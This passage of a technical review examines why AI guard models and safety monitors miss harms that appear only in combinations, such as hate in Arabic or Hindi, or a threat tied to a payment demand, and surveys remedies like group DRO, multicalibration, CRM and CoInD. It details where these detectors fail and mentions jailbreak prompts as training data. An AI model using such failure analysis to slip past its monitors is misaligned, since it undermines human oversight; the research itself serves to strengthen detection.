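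PolyGuard has much higher recall, but it flags more than half of all cases. A fairer measure is how often a model scores a random hateful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. PolyGuard scored 0.87 in English, 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi. Individual native speakers could classify the cases well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases) of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi.

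A larger model helped little in the weakest languages. Moving from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard to the 8-billion-parameter version raised the average ranking score from 0.65 to 0.81 in the other nine languages, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic, and the score stayed at 0.54 in Hindi.

Hindi also has the lowest false-alarm rate for both models in the table, so anyone who looked only at false alarms would conclude that Hindi speakers get the fairest treatment. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, guards against this mistake by highlighting low false-alarm rates only for models that catch at least half of the harmful content.

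Each language had only about 140 implicit-hate cases, built from about 20 templates, so some gap between the best and worst language would appear by chance. Sabadin and colleagues estimated that chance gap at about 24 points for the larger Qwen3Guard, but the actual gap was 69. Two other reasons for caution are that the guard models were built to judge requests to a chatbot, which makes hate-speech moderation outside their intended task, and that all three researchers work for or advise a company that develops a rival approach to detecting harm.

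Recall also drops outside English on XSafety, a multilingual set of prompts that covers a broader range of harms. *CultureGuard* (2025) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 47.6% of the harmful prompts in English, 24.2% in French, 22.8% in German and 22.7% in Arabic. Nemotron-Safety-Guard-V2 caught 70.1% in English and between 11.2% and 24.4% in the six other languages tested. Because these figures average over many kinds of harm, they can't be used to tell whether recall is especially low for particular combinations of language and harm.

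### Weak language or missing combination

A guard model that misses hate in Arabic may handle Arabic poorly in general, in which case it should miss other harms in Arabic too. Or it may handle Arabic well enough and recognise hate in English, yet still miss hate in Arabic. Only the second case is a failure on a combination, and a tester needs to try several harms in several languages to distinguish the two.

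Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *SalamahBench*, have a measure that fits this purpose. They took 8,270 harmful prompts in Modern Standard Arabic, had a language model translate them into five regional varieties, and recorded how often chatbots gave unsafe answers. For each kind of harm and each dialect, they calculate:

deviation = (change in the unsafe rate for this harm) − (average change over all harms)

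Both changes are measured from Modern Standard Arabic to the dialect. If the dialect is hard in general, all the rates change by similar amounts and the deviation is near zero. A large deviation points to a particular combination of harm and dialect. For instance, the chatbot ALLaM 2 gave unsafe answers to 22.9% of the intellectual-property prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and 40.4% in Moroccan Arabic, a rise of 17.5 points. Its average rise in Moroccan Arabic was 0.9 points, so the deviation is 16.6 points.

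That category is small, however, and the rates describe chatbots, whose failures may differ from those of detectors. Qwen3Guard also decided which answers were unsafe, so if it misses harm in a dialect, the chatbot will look safer in that dialect than it is. This is a serious problem with using guard models as judges. When Abdelnasser and colleagues compared PolyGuard with human labels, it caught only 6.7% of the unsafe answers. Its 84.1% recall on Arabic hate in the other study is weak evidence of how it handles chatbot answers, although the two tests also cover different harms.

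For Hindi in Latin script, Sabadin and colleagues argue that particular systems are at fault, because an ordinary toxicity classifier caught 81.4% of the implicit hate. But that classifier also flagged 57.7% of the harmless cases, and its ranking score was only 0.64, so it may not have handled the text well either. PolyGuard's training data included Hindi, but that doesn't show whether it can process Hindi in Latin script. Testing the same models on explicit hate in that script would help explain the failures. If a guard model caught explicit hate and missed only implicit hate, poor handling of the script would be a less likely explanation, though recognising implicit hate requires a better command of the language.

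Another approach changes the training data and keeps the languages fixed. *IndicGuard* (2026) compares a model trained on generic safety data in eleven languages with one that also gets examples of harms specific to Indian society. A third version adds jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. If recall on the culture-specific harms rises when those examples are added, language can't have been the only cause of the misses. The extra examples also provide more text in each language, so a strict comparison would give the generic model an equal amount of extra generic data.

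### Filling cells with translations and matched negatives

Translation is the easiest way to cover many combinations at once. *OMNIGUARD* (2025) translated English examples into 52 other languages and 20 ciphers, so every harm in the English data appears in 73 languages and formats, including English.

But translation can leave out some of the most harmful prompts. Abdelnasser and colleagues note that the model used to translate an earlier test set, PolyGuardPrompts, refused some of the prompts, which biased the Arabic version towards less harmful content. In their own work they detected 157 refusals and resolved all but two by retrying or switching to another model. Testing on translations can also hide gaps in translated training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model trained on translated English data and tested on PolyGuardPrompts, which is also translated from English,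 though from a different source. A model that scores well on such a test may still miss harms that native speakers phrase in their own way.

When only the combination is harmful, the training data needs safe examples of each feature on its own as well as harmful examples of the combination. Suppose a guard model trains on 1,000 extortion messages and 9,000 ordinary ones. A model that flags every threat makes no errors. If the developer adds 500 bare threats and 500 bare payment demands, all labelled "safe", the same model gets 500 of the 11,000 messages wrong, or 4.5%, and training now penalises those errors. If the developer added only the bare threats, a model could still make no errors by flagging every payment demand.

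Guard models' training data appears to lack matched negatives for hate speech. In Sabadin and colleagues' test, the smaller Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs and about 65% of the counter-speech. A broad safety policy could also explain some of these false alarms, so they don't prove on their own that the training data lacked matched negatives.

### Generating the missing cell

A generative model might produce examples of a combination that nobody can collect, but it may have learned from the same incomplete data. Gaudi and colleagues trained an ordinary diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, on the CelebA photographs, leaving out those of blond women. When they asked it for blond women, it produced faces with male traits such as beards.

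The reason lies in what the model learns about one feature on its own. Let x be an image, C₁ its hair colour and C₂ its gender. The training data give:

p_train(x | C₁) = Σ p(x | C₁, C₂) · p_train(C₂ | C₁), summed over the values of C₂

Every blond person in this training set is a man, so the distribution for "blond" is the same as the one for "blond man". Combining it with "woman" therefore produces an incoherent result.

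Their remedy, CoInD, assumes that the features vary independently and that each is recognisable from the image. A diffusion model works with scores, where the score s is the direction in which a small change to the image would most increase its log-probability. Under the assumption, the scores satisfy:

s(x, C₁, C₂) − s(x, C₁) − s(x, C₂) + s(x) = 0

The left side has the same form as the interaction contrast. CoInD adds the squared size of the left side to the ordinary training loss, multiplied by a weight that sets how strongly to enforce independence. With more than two features, it picks two at random for each training example. The three cells in the data then determine what the model generates for the fourth.

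Gaudi and colleagues checked the images with classifiers trained on all four cells. Both requested features were present in 41.3% of the ordinary model's images and 85.4% of CoInD's. An ordinary diffusion model trained on all four cells reached 96.6%.

They then generated 20,000 images, split evenly across the four cells, and trained a new classifier for blond hair only on these. The table compares it with classifiers trained on real photographs. Group DRO is a training method that minimises the error in the worst cell, and CRM is the additive energy classifier of Mahajan and colleagues.

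| Training data and method | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs, ordinary training | 87.0% | 4.0% |
| Real photographs, group DRO | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Real photographs, CRM | 93.0% | 73.3% |
| Images from an ordinary diffusion model | 90.0% | 55.8% |
| Images from CoInD | 84.1% | 80.7% |

The ordinary diffusion model's flawed images raised worst-group accuracy from 4.0% to 55.8%, so covering all four cells helps a good deal even when many of the examples are wrong. CoInD added another 25 points. Gaudi and colleagues say it beat earlier methods by 9%, which matches its lead over group DRO, but its lead over CRM is 7.4 points. They copied the results for real photographs from Mahajan and colleagues, while their own classifiers used images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, so a lead of this size is weak evidence. Their comparison of the two diffusion models is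 more reliable because they ran both under the same settings.

CoInD also had the lowest overall accuracy in the table, which the paper attributes to a trade-off between realistic images and independent features. If the missing combination rarely occurs in use, a detector trained this way could make more mistakes in total than an ordinary one.

Using the method for safety data would also require the developer to choose the features in advance and label every training example for all of them. Adding a new value would mean retraining the generator. The method also excludes features that influence each other, as threats and payment demands may well do. In the test, the label was itself one of the features, so a generated picture of a blond woman counted as blond by definition. A generator could combine a threat with a payment demand, but someone would still have to decide whether the result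 is harmful.

Developers who need text usually ask a general-purpose language model to write the missing examples. Its training data covers far more combinations than that of a face generator trained on three cells, but the model may refuse the request or soften the threat without saying so. The check Gaudi and colleagues ran on their generated faces would work here too. People or separately trained classifiers can look for each feature in every generated message, and the developer can discard any message that lacks one.

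## Training objectives for rare and unseen combinations

Ordinary training minimises a classifier's average loss, where the loss on an example measures how far the classifier's answer is from the correct label. Grouping the examples by cell shows how much each cell counts:

average loss = Σ p(z) · L(z)

Here p(z) is the share of training examples in cell z, and L(z) is the average loss on them. Suppose a developer has 10,000 messages: 9,000 ordinary ones, 490 with only a threat, 490 with only a payment demand, and 20 with both, which are extortion. Extortion has a weight of 0.002. Suppose also that the detector misses all 20 extortion messages. A change that caught ten of them but flagged 0.5% of the ordinary messages would remove ten errors and add 45, so training would favour leaving the detector as it is. If the training data had no extortion messages, the weight would be zero, and the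 detector's performance on extortion would not affect the objective.

### Minimising the loss in the worst cell

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average with the loss in the cell where the classifier currently does worst:

minimise the maximum of L(z) over all cells z in the training data

Under this objective, catching ten of the twenty extortion messages would justify 45 false alarms, because the error rate in the worst cell would fall from 100% to 50%. During training, the algorithm gives each cell a weight, raises the weights of the cells with the highest loss, and updates the network to reduce the weighted total loss.

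Sagawa, Koh and colleagues found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) that this fails on large neural networks without further precautions. A large network can memorise all twenty extortion messages. Its training loss is then close to zero in every cell, so there is no worst cell left to improve, even if the network still misses most new extortion messages. Penalising large weights more strongly or stopping training early largely solved the problem. Worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

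Wrong labels can also harm group DRO. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that if one group has many wrong labels, the learner may overfit to them to reduce that group's loss. Joint cells are at particular risk because their labels are likely to be less accurate.

Group DRO can't act directly on an empty cell, because the maximum only covers cells that have examples. Mahajan and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds. Group DRO scored 87.3% in the worst cell when training included all four combinations of bird and background, against 62.3% for ordinary training. When they withheld one cell at a time, group DRO's worst-cell accuracy averaged 42.3%, about the same as the 43.0% from ordinary training.

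Group DRO got the lowest score, 11.7%, when landbirds on water were withheld from training, while ordinary training got 28.0%. Every training picture with water then showed a waterbird. Group DRO probably scored lower because it put extra weight on waterbirds on land, which would make "waterbird" a more likely answer everywhere.

Group DRO can still help indirectly when a combination is missing from training. In tests on CelebA photographs that withheld one combination of hair colour and gender at a time, average accuracy on the worst combination was 67.8% with group DRO and 39.0% with ordinary training. A rare combination that does appear in training can discourage a shortcut that would also have caused errors on the missing one.

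### Calibrating the scores in every group

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often messages are actually unsafe, so that 80% of the messages it scores at 0.8 are unsafe. It can be calibrated overall and still score a small group of messages far too low, as long as errors elsewhere cancel this out. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires calibrated scores within every group of a chosen family. The groups may overlap and may be defined by combinations of features, such as "contains a threat and a payment demand".

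Their algorithm adjusts the scores of a finished classifier, using labelled examples:

1. Sort the scores into narrow bins.
2. For each group and bin, compare the average score with the share of examples that are actually unsafe.
3. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, shift the scores of those examples by the difference.
4. Repeat until no violations remain, since a shift for one group can upset another.

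If 40 messages with both features have scores around 0.3 and 36 of them are unsafe, the algorithm raises their scores by about 0.6. It then applies the same shift to new messages that have both features and scores in the same range.

How well this protects a small group depends on how one measures the error. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, use this condition:

|E[h(x) · g(f(x)) · (y − f(x))]| ≤ α · τ

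The score is f(x) and the label is y. The function h is 1 for inputs in the group and 0 otherwise, g is 1 for scores in a given interval and 0 otherwise, α is the tolerance, and τ sets the scale. The average E runs over all inputs, so errors in a small group have little effect on it. If extortion makes up 0.2% of messages and always gets a score of 0.1, the left side is 0.002 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.0018. With τ = 1, the detector would pass at a tolerance of 0.01 despite its large error on extortion.

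Tax and colleagues also give a scale that shrinks with the square root of the group's size. Here it would be √(0.002 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.013, so the detector would fail even at a tolerance of 0.1. But no scale helps with an empty group, because both sides are zero.

Small groups also need a lot of data. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) gives the typical sample requirement for the original algorithm as proportional to 1/(α⁴λ^1.5), where α is the tolerance and λ is the bin width. With both set to 0.1, that is about 316,000 examples, before multiplying by an unknown constant. Halving the tolerance multiplies the requirement by 16.

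Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times to see whether the methods help in practice. On tables of personal data, the researchers found no significant benefit for neural networks. On images and text, the original multicalibration algorithm reduced calibration error in the worst group in five of six tests, sometimes by more than half.

One of those tests used CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, with groups defined by words such as "Muslim" and "Black". DistilBERT, a small language model, had a calibration error of 0.060 in its worst group. The original multicalibration algorithm reduced this to 0.043. Isotonic regression, a standard method that adjusts all scores along a single rising curve without using group information, reduced it to 0.032. Accuracy stayed close to 91.5% with both methods, so they improved calibration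 without changing many verdicts.

*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites similar evidence that a separate multicalibration step can do worse than ordinary calibration. But *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports that such a step usually reduces the error further, though some classifiers leave little room for improvement.

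Tax and colleagues at Meta report the most favourable results. Their method finds the groups itself by fitting decision trees to the features and the current scores. On 11 tabular datasets, it cut multicalibration error by an average of 56%, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original algorithm. The reduction was 93% on a dataset of 3.2 million people but only 3% to 4% on the two smallest datasets, which had 11,000 and 30,000 examples. Hansen and colleagues used tabular datasets of between 10,000 and 200,000 examples, so the amount of data may explain much of the disagreement.

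Multicalibration is also harder to apply to safety detectors, because a moderation system has to work out whether a message belongs to the group "threat and payment demand", whereas a bank already knows its customers' ages. If the system's threat detector misses threats in messages that mention money, those messages are left out of the group, and multicalibration won't correct their scores.

### Deriving the missing cell from the others

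Compositional Risk Minimization, or CRM, is the method of Mahajan and colleagues for cells with no examples at all. It replaces the missing data with an assumption about how features shape an input:

p(x|z) = exp(−Σ Eᵢ(x, zᵢ)) / Z(z)

Each feature i has an energy Eᵢ, which is low when the input x looks typical of that feature's value zᵢ. The constant Z(z) makes the probabilities in each cell sum to one. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, an input must fit all the features to have high probability.

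With two yes-or-no features, write E₁₀ for the total energy in the cell with only the first feature, and so on. Then:

E₁₀ + E₀₁ − E₀₀
= [E₁(x,1) + E₂(x,0)] + [E₁(x,0) + E₂(x,1)] − [E₁(x,0) + E₂(x,0)]
= E₁(x,1) + E₂(x,1)
= E₁₁

The three cells in the training data therefore determine the fourth, up to the constant Z. In terms of probabilities:

p(x | both) ∝ p(x | first only) · p(x | second only) / p(x | neither)

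This amounts to an interaction contrast of zero on a logarithmic scale, the condition that CoInD imposes when it generates images.

Suppose messages come in only four kinds of wording. The first three columns of numbers give each kind's share in the training cells, and the last two derive the missing cell.

| Wording | Neither | Threat only | Payment demand only | Threat × demand ÷ neither | Both, predicted |
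|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Hostile | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| About money | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Hostile and about money | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.79 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.02 | 1.00 |

For a message that is both hostile and about money, a classifier trained on equal numbers from the first three cells puts the chance of a threat at 0.40 / (0.10 + 0.40 + 0.40) = 44%, and the chance of a payment demand is the same. It therefore predicts neither, because it has learned that the two never occur together. Adding the fourth cell, and treating all four as equally common, raises each probability to (0.40 + 0.79) / (0.10 + 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.79) = 70%.

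Calculating Z for real images or text would mean summing over every possible input. CRM avoids this by training a classifier to predict the cell:

1. A pretrained network with one added linear layer produces an energy for each value of each feature. The score for a cell is −Σ Eᵢ(x, zᵢ) + log p(z) − B(z), where p(z) is the cell's share of the training data and B(z) is a learned offset. Ordinary training on the filled cells sets the energies and offsets.
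2. For use, replace p(z) with q(z), the cell's expected frequency after deployment. Mahajan and colleagues treat all cells as equally common when this is unknown.
3. Replace B(z) with a new offset B*(z), calculated for every cell, including those with no examples.
4. Convert the scores into probabilities. To find the probability of a threat, add up the probabilities of all cells that contain one.

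The new offset uses only the training inputs:

B*(z) = log of the average over x of [exp(−Σ Eᵢ(x, zᵢ)) / D(x)]

D(x) is the sum of the exponentials of the step 1 scores over the cells in training, and it is proportional to how common the input x is in training. Dividing by D(x) cancels out the uneven frequency of the training inputs, so the average estimates Z up to a constant shared by all cells. In the example, B* for the joint cell would be log 2.02. This should work well when some training messages resemble extortion, as they do here. When almost none do, a few unusual examples could dominate the average.

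### Which unseen cells can be reached

Mahajan and colleagues prove that CRM gives the correct probabilities for certain unseen cells under three conditions. The data must follow the additive form, the first-step classifier must match the training distribution perfectly, and the developer must know how common each cell will be in deployment.

To find out which cells the theorem covers, write each one as a list of ones and zeros for "no threat", "threat", "no demand" and "demand". The joint cell is then a combination of the three others:

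[0,1,0,1] = [0,1,1,0] + [1,0,0,1] − [1,0,1,0]

CRM can generalise to any cell whose list is a weighted sum of the training cells' lists, with weights that add up to one. The weights can be negative, and here they are 1, 1 and −1. Mahajan and colleagues call this set of cells the discrete affine hull, and they show that a model can fit all the training data perfectly and still be wrong on cells outside it.

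If the training data contain only ordinary messages and extortion, a classifier cannot learn to recognise a threat made without a payment demand. Threats and payment demands always appear together in such data, which therefore provide no way to separate the evidence for one from the evidence for the other.

With more values per feature, the training cells have to be connected through shared values. Suppose a developer has examples of three harms in English, one of those harms in Arabic and one in Polish. These five cells determine the other four. But if the Arabic examples all showed a fourth harm that appeared in no other language, the developer couldn't use them to infer how the first three look in Arabic.

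For yes-or-no features, ordinary inputs and inputs with each feature alone are enough. The 23 features of the *GAVEL* monitor have more than eight million possible combinations. Training would need examples of only 24 of them, and additivity would determine the rest. In practice, the errors would add up, because the energy of a message with five features is the sum of five estimated energies minus four times the baseline.

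Mahajan and colleagues also consider training cells drawn at random. With m features of d values each, drawing 2c(md + d log d) cells is enough to reach every combination with a probability above 1 − 1/c, provided d is large enough. Five features with 20 values each have 3.2 million combinations, and the formula gives about 3,200 draws for a probability of 90%. Real gaps are seldom random, though, since a language with few examples of one harm often has few of the others.

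### Results with one cell withheld

Mahajan and colleagues tested CRM on four image datasets and two text datasets. For five datasets, they withheld each cell in turn from training and validation, then tested on all the cells. For NICO++, they left out the 23 cells with the fewest images. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over the withheld cells and three training runs. Logit adjustment shifts a classifier's scores to offset how often each label occurs with each value of the other feature. The table gives the better of two versions of this method.

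| Dataset | Label and other feature | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Logit adjustment | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | bird type, background | 43.0% | 42.3% | 77.3% | 78.7% |
| CelebA | blond hair, gender | 39.0% | 67.8% | 57.4% | 81.8% |
| MetaShift | cat or dog, indoors or outdoors | 60.5% | 63.8% | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| MultiNLI | relation between two sentences, negation words | 7.5% | 34.3% | 55.0% | 58.7% |
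| CivilComments | toxicity, identity mentioned | 55.9% | 61.6% | 65.7% | 67.9% |
| NICO++ | object class, context | 35.3% | 36.7% | 35.3% | 40.3% |

CRM has the highest figure in every row, but its lead is often small, and on Waterbirds and NICO++ it could be due to chance. When the withheld combination was landbirds on water, one version of logit adjustment got 78.7% and CRM got 73.0%.

CelebA shows how much depends on which cell is missing.

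| Withheld cell | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 37.7% | 75.0% | 81.0% |
| Non-blond men | 86.7% | 72.7% | 85.0% |
| Blond women | 4.0% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| Blond men | 27.7% | 51.7% | 88.0% |

Without non-blond men, ordinary training did slightly better than CRM. Without blond men, CRM beat group DRO by 36 points.

The most striking result was on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. When Mahajan and colleagues left contradictions without negation words out of training, ordinary training and group DRO both scored 0.0% in the worst cell, while CRM scored 63.5%.

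The new offset, B*, accounts for much of CRM's success. With the learned offset B instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 81.8% to 58.9% on CelebA and from 67.9% to 52.4% on CivilComments.

CRM's advantage grew when the researchers added three more features to CelebA, making 32 cells. CRM scored 63.2%, while the best other method scored 34.3%. This may be partly because CRM gave each feature its own energy, while the other methods treated the four features besides hair colour as a single feature with 16 values.

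When every cell had training examples, CRM had no consistent advantage. Group DRO did better on CelebA (91.0% against 89.0%) and MetaShift (80.7% against 74.7%), while CRM did better on both text datasets. A developer with a fair number of examples in every cell could reasonably try group DRO first.

### When the combination has evidence of its own

The additive form can fit any messages in the three training cells, because one can choose E₀₀, E₁₀ and E₀₁ to match them. The assumption restricts only the missing cell, so no check on the training data can show whether it is true. Testing it requires examples that combine both features, although a number too small for training may be enough.

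Additivity fails when the joint cell contains evidence that neither feature produces alone. In general:

E₁₁ = E₁₀ + E₀₁ − E₀₀ + I(x)

CRM assumes that the interaction term I(x) is zero or constant (Z absorbs a constant). Suppose that phrases tying a threat to a payment, such as "unless you pay", occur in one message in 1,000 in each training cell, since there is little to tie together when either part is missing. CRM then predicts a rate of 0.001 × 0.001 / 0.001 = 0.001 in the joint cell, or about 0.0005 after dividing by the 2.02 from the earlier example.

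If 60% of extortion messages really contain such a phrase and the four cells are equally common, a message containing it would be extortion more than 99% of the time. Judging by the phrase alone, CRM would put the chance at 14%, below the 25% it would assume before reading the message.

The image experiments probably make the additive assumption look more reliable than it is. Mahajan and colleagues show that the additive form holds when each feature controls its own part of the input, and in a Waterbirds picture the bird and the background occupy mostly separate pixels. In text, a threat and a payment demand can share a sentence, and each can change how people phrase the other. Features also interact in Atzmon and colleagues' example of white wine, whose yellow colour is hard to predict from white things and red wine.

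CRM therefore solves at most part of the problem when harm exists only in the combination. If the training labels identify the features, CRM can help recognise messages that contain both, but the developer still has to add a written rule that such messages are unsafe.

That rule is good enough only if the presence of both features makes a message harmful. Take a landlord who writes, "Your rent of $500 is due on Friday. If the parties don't stop, I'll tell the council." The message contains a payment demand and a threat, but it isn't extortion, because paying the rent wouldn't remove the threat. A detector has to recognise whether the threat depends on the payment. It can learn this only from messages with both features, so the developer needs labelled examples of extortion and of harmless messages like the landlord's. With those examples, group DRO can also act on the joint cell.

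### Use on safety detectors

The Sagawa, Hansen and Mahajan teams did not test these objectives on a guard model or on a monitor that reads another model's activations. Tax and colleagues mention content moderation as a use for calibration. They report that their method beat a standard calibration technique on 24 of 27 models in live use at Meta, but they don't say what those models do.

CivilComments is the closest substitute. Mahajan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model far smaller than most current guard models, and withheld each of 16 combinations of toxicity and identity in turn. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 36.3% to 65.3% with ordinary training and from 60.0% to 71.0% with CRM. Ordinary training did worst when the missing comments mentioned LGBTQ people, Muslims, Black people or white people. But average accuracy across all 16 combinations was 78.4% for both methods,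 so CRM raised accuracy on the weakest combinations and lowered it on others. The test also provides little evidence about harm that exists only in a combination, because a toxic comment is toxic whichever group it mentions.

Like CoInD, CRM needs a label for every feature of every training example. *GAVEL*'s training texts have only one label each, so "You will regret this unless you pay me" would end up in the threat-only cell even though it also demands payment. CRM would then derive the joint cell from an inaccurate model of threats without demands.

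The assumed cell frequencies also matter, since extortion is much rarer than ordinary chat. In the worked example, CRM assigns a 47% chance of extortion to a message that is hostile and about money if the four cells are equally common. If 97% of messages are ordinary and each of the other three cells has 1%, the chance is 7%. Treating the cells as equally common therefore works like lowering the detector's threshold, and it produces more false alarms. When Mahajan and colleagues used the true frequencies of the CivilComments test set instead of equal ones, average accuracy rose from 83.7% to 87.0%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 67.9% to 48.1%.

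## Whether the internal representation keeps features separate

A detector with good training data can still miss extortion if the model underneath it encodes a threat differently whenever a payment demand is present. This affects probes and guard models alike, since a guard model's last layer reads the representation much as a probe does. In the simplest case, called linear factorisation, the representation h of an input is a sum of one vector per feature:

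h(z) = u₁(z₁) + u₂(z₂) + … + uₘ(zₘ)

Here uᵢ(zᵢ) is the vector for value zᵢ of feature i. With ten harms and ten languages, 20 vectors would describe all 100 combinations. If the features are threats and payment demands, adding a threat would shift a message's vector by the same amount whether or not the message also demands money. The interaction contrast of the vectors for the four combinations, h₁₁ − h₁₀ − h₀₁ + h₀₀, would then be zero.

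In the data-scaling study, networks trained from scratch came close to this structure only after seeing most of the combinations. Even a perfect sum doesn't guarantee a working detector, because the vectors for different features can interfere with each other.

### How a payment demand can silence a threat detector

Suppose an ordinary message has the vector 0, a threat adds a unit vector u, and a payment demand adds a unit vector v. For a message with vector h, a threat detector computes the dot product u·h, which measures how far h extends in the direction of u, and flags the message if the result is above 0.5.

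If u·v = −ρ, a bare threat scores u·u = 1, and an extortion message scores u·(u + v) = 1 − ρ. When ρ is 0.5 or more, the two vectors are at least 120 degrees apart and the detector does not flag extortion. The table shows the scores for three values of ρ.

| Message | Vector | Score if u·v = −0.6 | Score if u·v = 0 | Score if u·v = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat only | u | 1 | 1 | 1 |
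| Payment demand only | v | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Both | u + v | 0.4 | 1 | 1.6 |

With an overlap of −0.6, the detector misses extortion. With an overlap of 0.6, it catches extortion but also flags every invoice.

The developer can still recover the threat in both cases. For a negative overlap, the developer can replace u with the direction w = (u + ρv) / (1 − ρ²), which is perpendicular to v. It gives a score of 1 to every message with a threat and 0 to every message without one. However, w is somewhat more sensitive to noise than u because it is longer (by 25% when ρ = 0.6).

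Ordinary training may not find this direction. When a straight boundary can separate the data, gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, the distance to the nearest examples on either side. If the training set has ordinary messages, bare threats and bare payment demands, the harmless example nearest to a bare threat is an ordinary message. The boundary therefore falls halfway between them, at u·h = 0.5, which gives the detector that misses extortion. Adding extortion messages to the training set would tilt the boundary to the correct angle.

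### When three cells determine the fourth

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove a general result about such cases. It holds under these conditions:

- There are k yes-or-no features, and each combination of them has one fixed vector.
- The model that produces the vectors stays fixed, while gradient descent trains a linear classifier for each feature with the usual cross-entropy loss.
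- The training set contains either 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of them all, or one starting combination and the k others that differ from it in a single feature.
- Whichever of the permitted training sets the developer uses, the classifiers get every combination right and assign the same probabilities to any given input.

For two features, both kinds of training set amount to any three of the four cells.

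Under these conditions, a representation generalises to every unseen combination if and only if it factorises linearly and its features are orthogonal, meaning that the shift one feature produces is perpendicular to the shift any other feature produces.

The proof uses the widest-margin boundary. In the smaller kind of training set, only one combination has the less common value of a given feature, so that combination must lie exactly on the edge of the margin. A different starting combination would put a different example there, but the classifier has to stay the same, so all combinations must lie on one edge of the margin or the other. Uselis and colleagues use this to show that switching a feature on always moves the vector straight across the margin by the same distance, and that switching any other feature moves it parallel to the boundary.

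The theorem depends heavily on the requirement of identical probabilities, which the researchers call an idealisation. If u·v = −0.3 in the extortion example, a threat detector trained on any three cells still classifies the fourth correctly, but its scores depend on which cell was missing. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a detector must fail whenever its features overlap slightly. It also assumes that developers retrain only the classifier, although the underlying model was also trained on one particular dataset.

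A representation needs at least k dimensions for linear classifiers to get every combination of k yes-or-no features right. In two dimensions, for example, three lines divide the plane into at most seven regions, too few for the eight combinations of three features. This shouldn't be a problem for a monitor with *GAVEL*'s 23 features, since the activation vectors of large language models have thousands of dimensions.

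### How close pretrained vision models come

The researchers also measured how closely models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families meet the two conditions. They used sets of images with known features, such as dSprites, in which simple figures vary in shape, size, colour, orientation and position. For each feature value, they averaged the vectors of all images with that value. They then tried to reconstruct each image's vector by adding up the averages for its feature values.

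The reconstructions captured 40% to 60% of the variation between images, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. This calculation covered only the part of the representation that linear classifiers use, with dimensions rescaled so that a few dominant ones couldn't inflate the result. The pretrained models' representations are thus only partly additive.

Orthogonality held better. On a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel, the similarity between directions for different features averaged 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network.

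In the extortion example, an overlap of −0.1 would only lower the score from 1 to 0.9. But small overlaps can add up. If a message had five other features that each overlapped with the threat by −0.1, the score would fall to 0.5 and the detector would miss the threat. Overlaps with opposite signs would partly cancel out. The average also doesn't rule out a much larger overlap between two particular features, which may be the two that matter.

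Uselis and colleagues also trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. On all three datasets in this test, models with more additive representations tended to be more accurate on the unseen combinations. The models also differed in their training data and methods, so this correlation doesn't establish that making a given model more additive would help it generalise.

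### Which features belong together

The landlord demanded rent and made an unrelated threat to report noisy parties. If the representation were only the sum of a threat vector and a payment vector, the landlord's message would have the same vector as a real extortion message, and no classifier, however complex, could tell them apart.

Binding means keeping track of which features belong to the same object or act. A four-cell test can miss a failure of binding, because the landlord's message and the extortion message are both in the joint cell. Testing for such a failure requires messages that contain the same features but relate them differently.

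*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) studied the problem in CLIP, which encodes images and text separately and matches them by comparing their vectors. CLIP is good at recognising that a picture contains red, blue, a square and a circle, but bad at telling a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle. However, earlier work had found that probes trained on CLIP's image vectors alone could identify the objects, so those vectors had to encode which colour went with which shape in some form.

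The researchers found that the vector for a scene with two objects is roughly the sum of one vector per object. Subtracting one object's vector and adding another's gave a vector that behaved like the one for the edited scene. They then removed different parts of the image vectors and trained new probes on what remained.

| Removed from the image vector | Accuracy on concepts | Accuracy on objects |
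|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94% | 96% |
| Vectors for individual concepts | 5% | 85% |
| Vectors for whole objects | 2% | 1% |

In one set of rendered images, sums of concept vectors explained up to 71% of the variation between scenes, and sums of object vectors explained up to 84%. An object's vector therefore contains more than the sum of its colour and shape vectors. A representation can look largely additive even though the information about which features belong together is in the part that sums of concept vectors don't explain.

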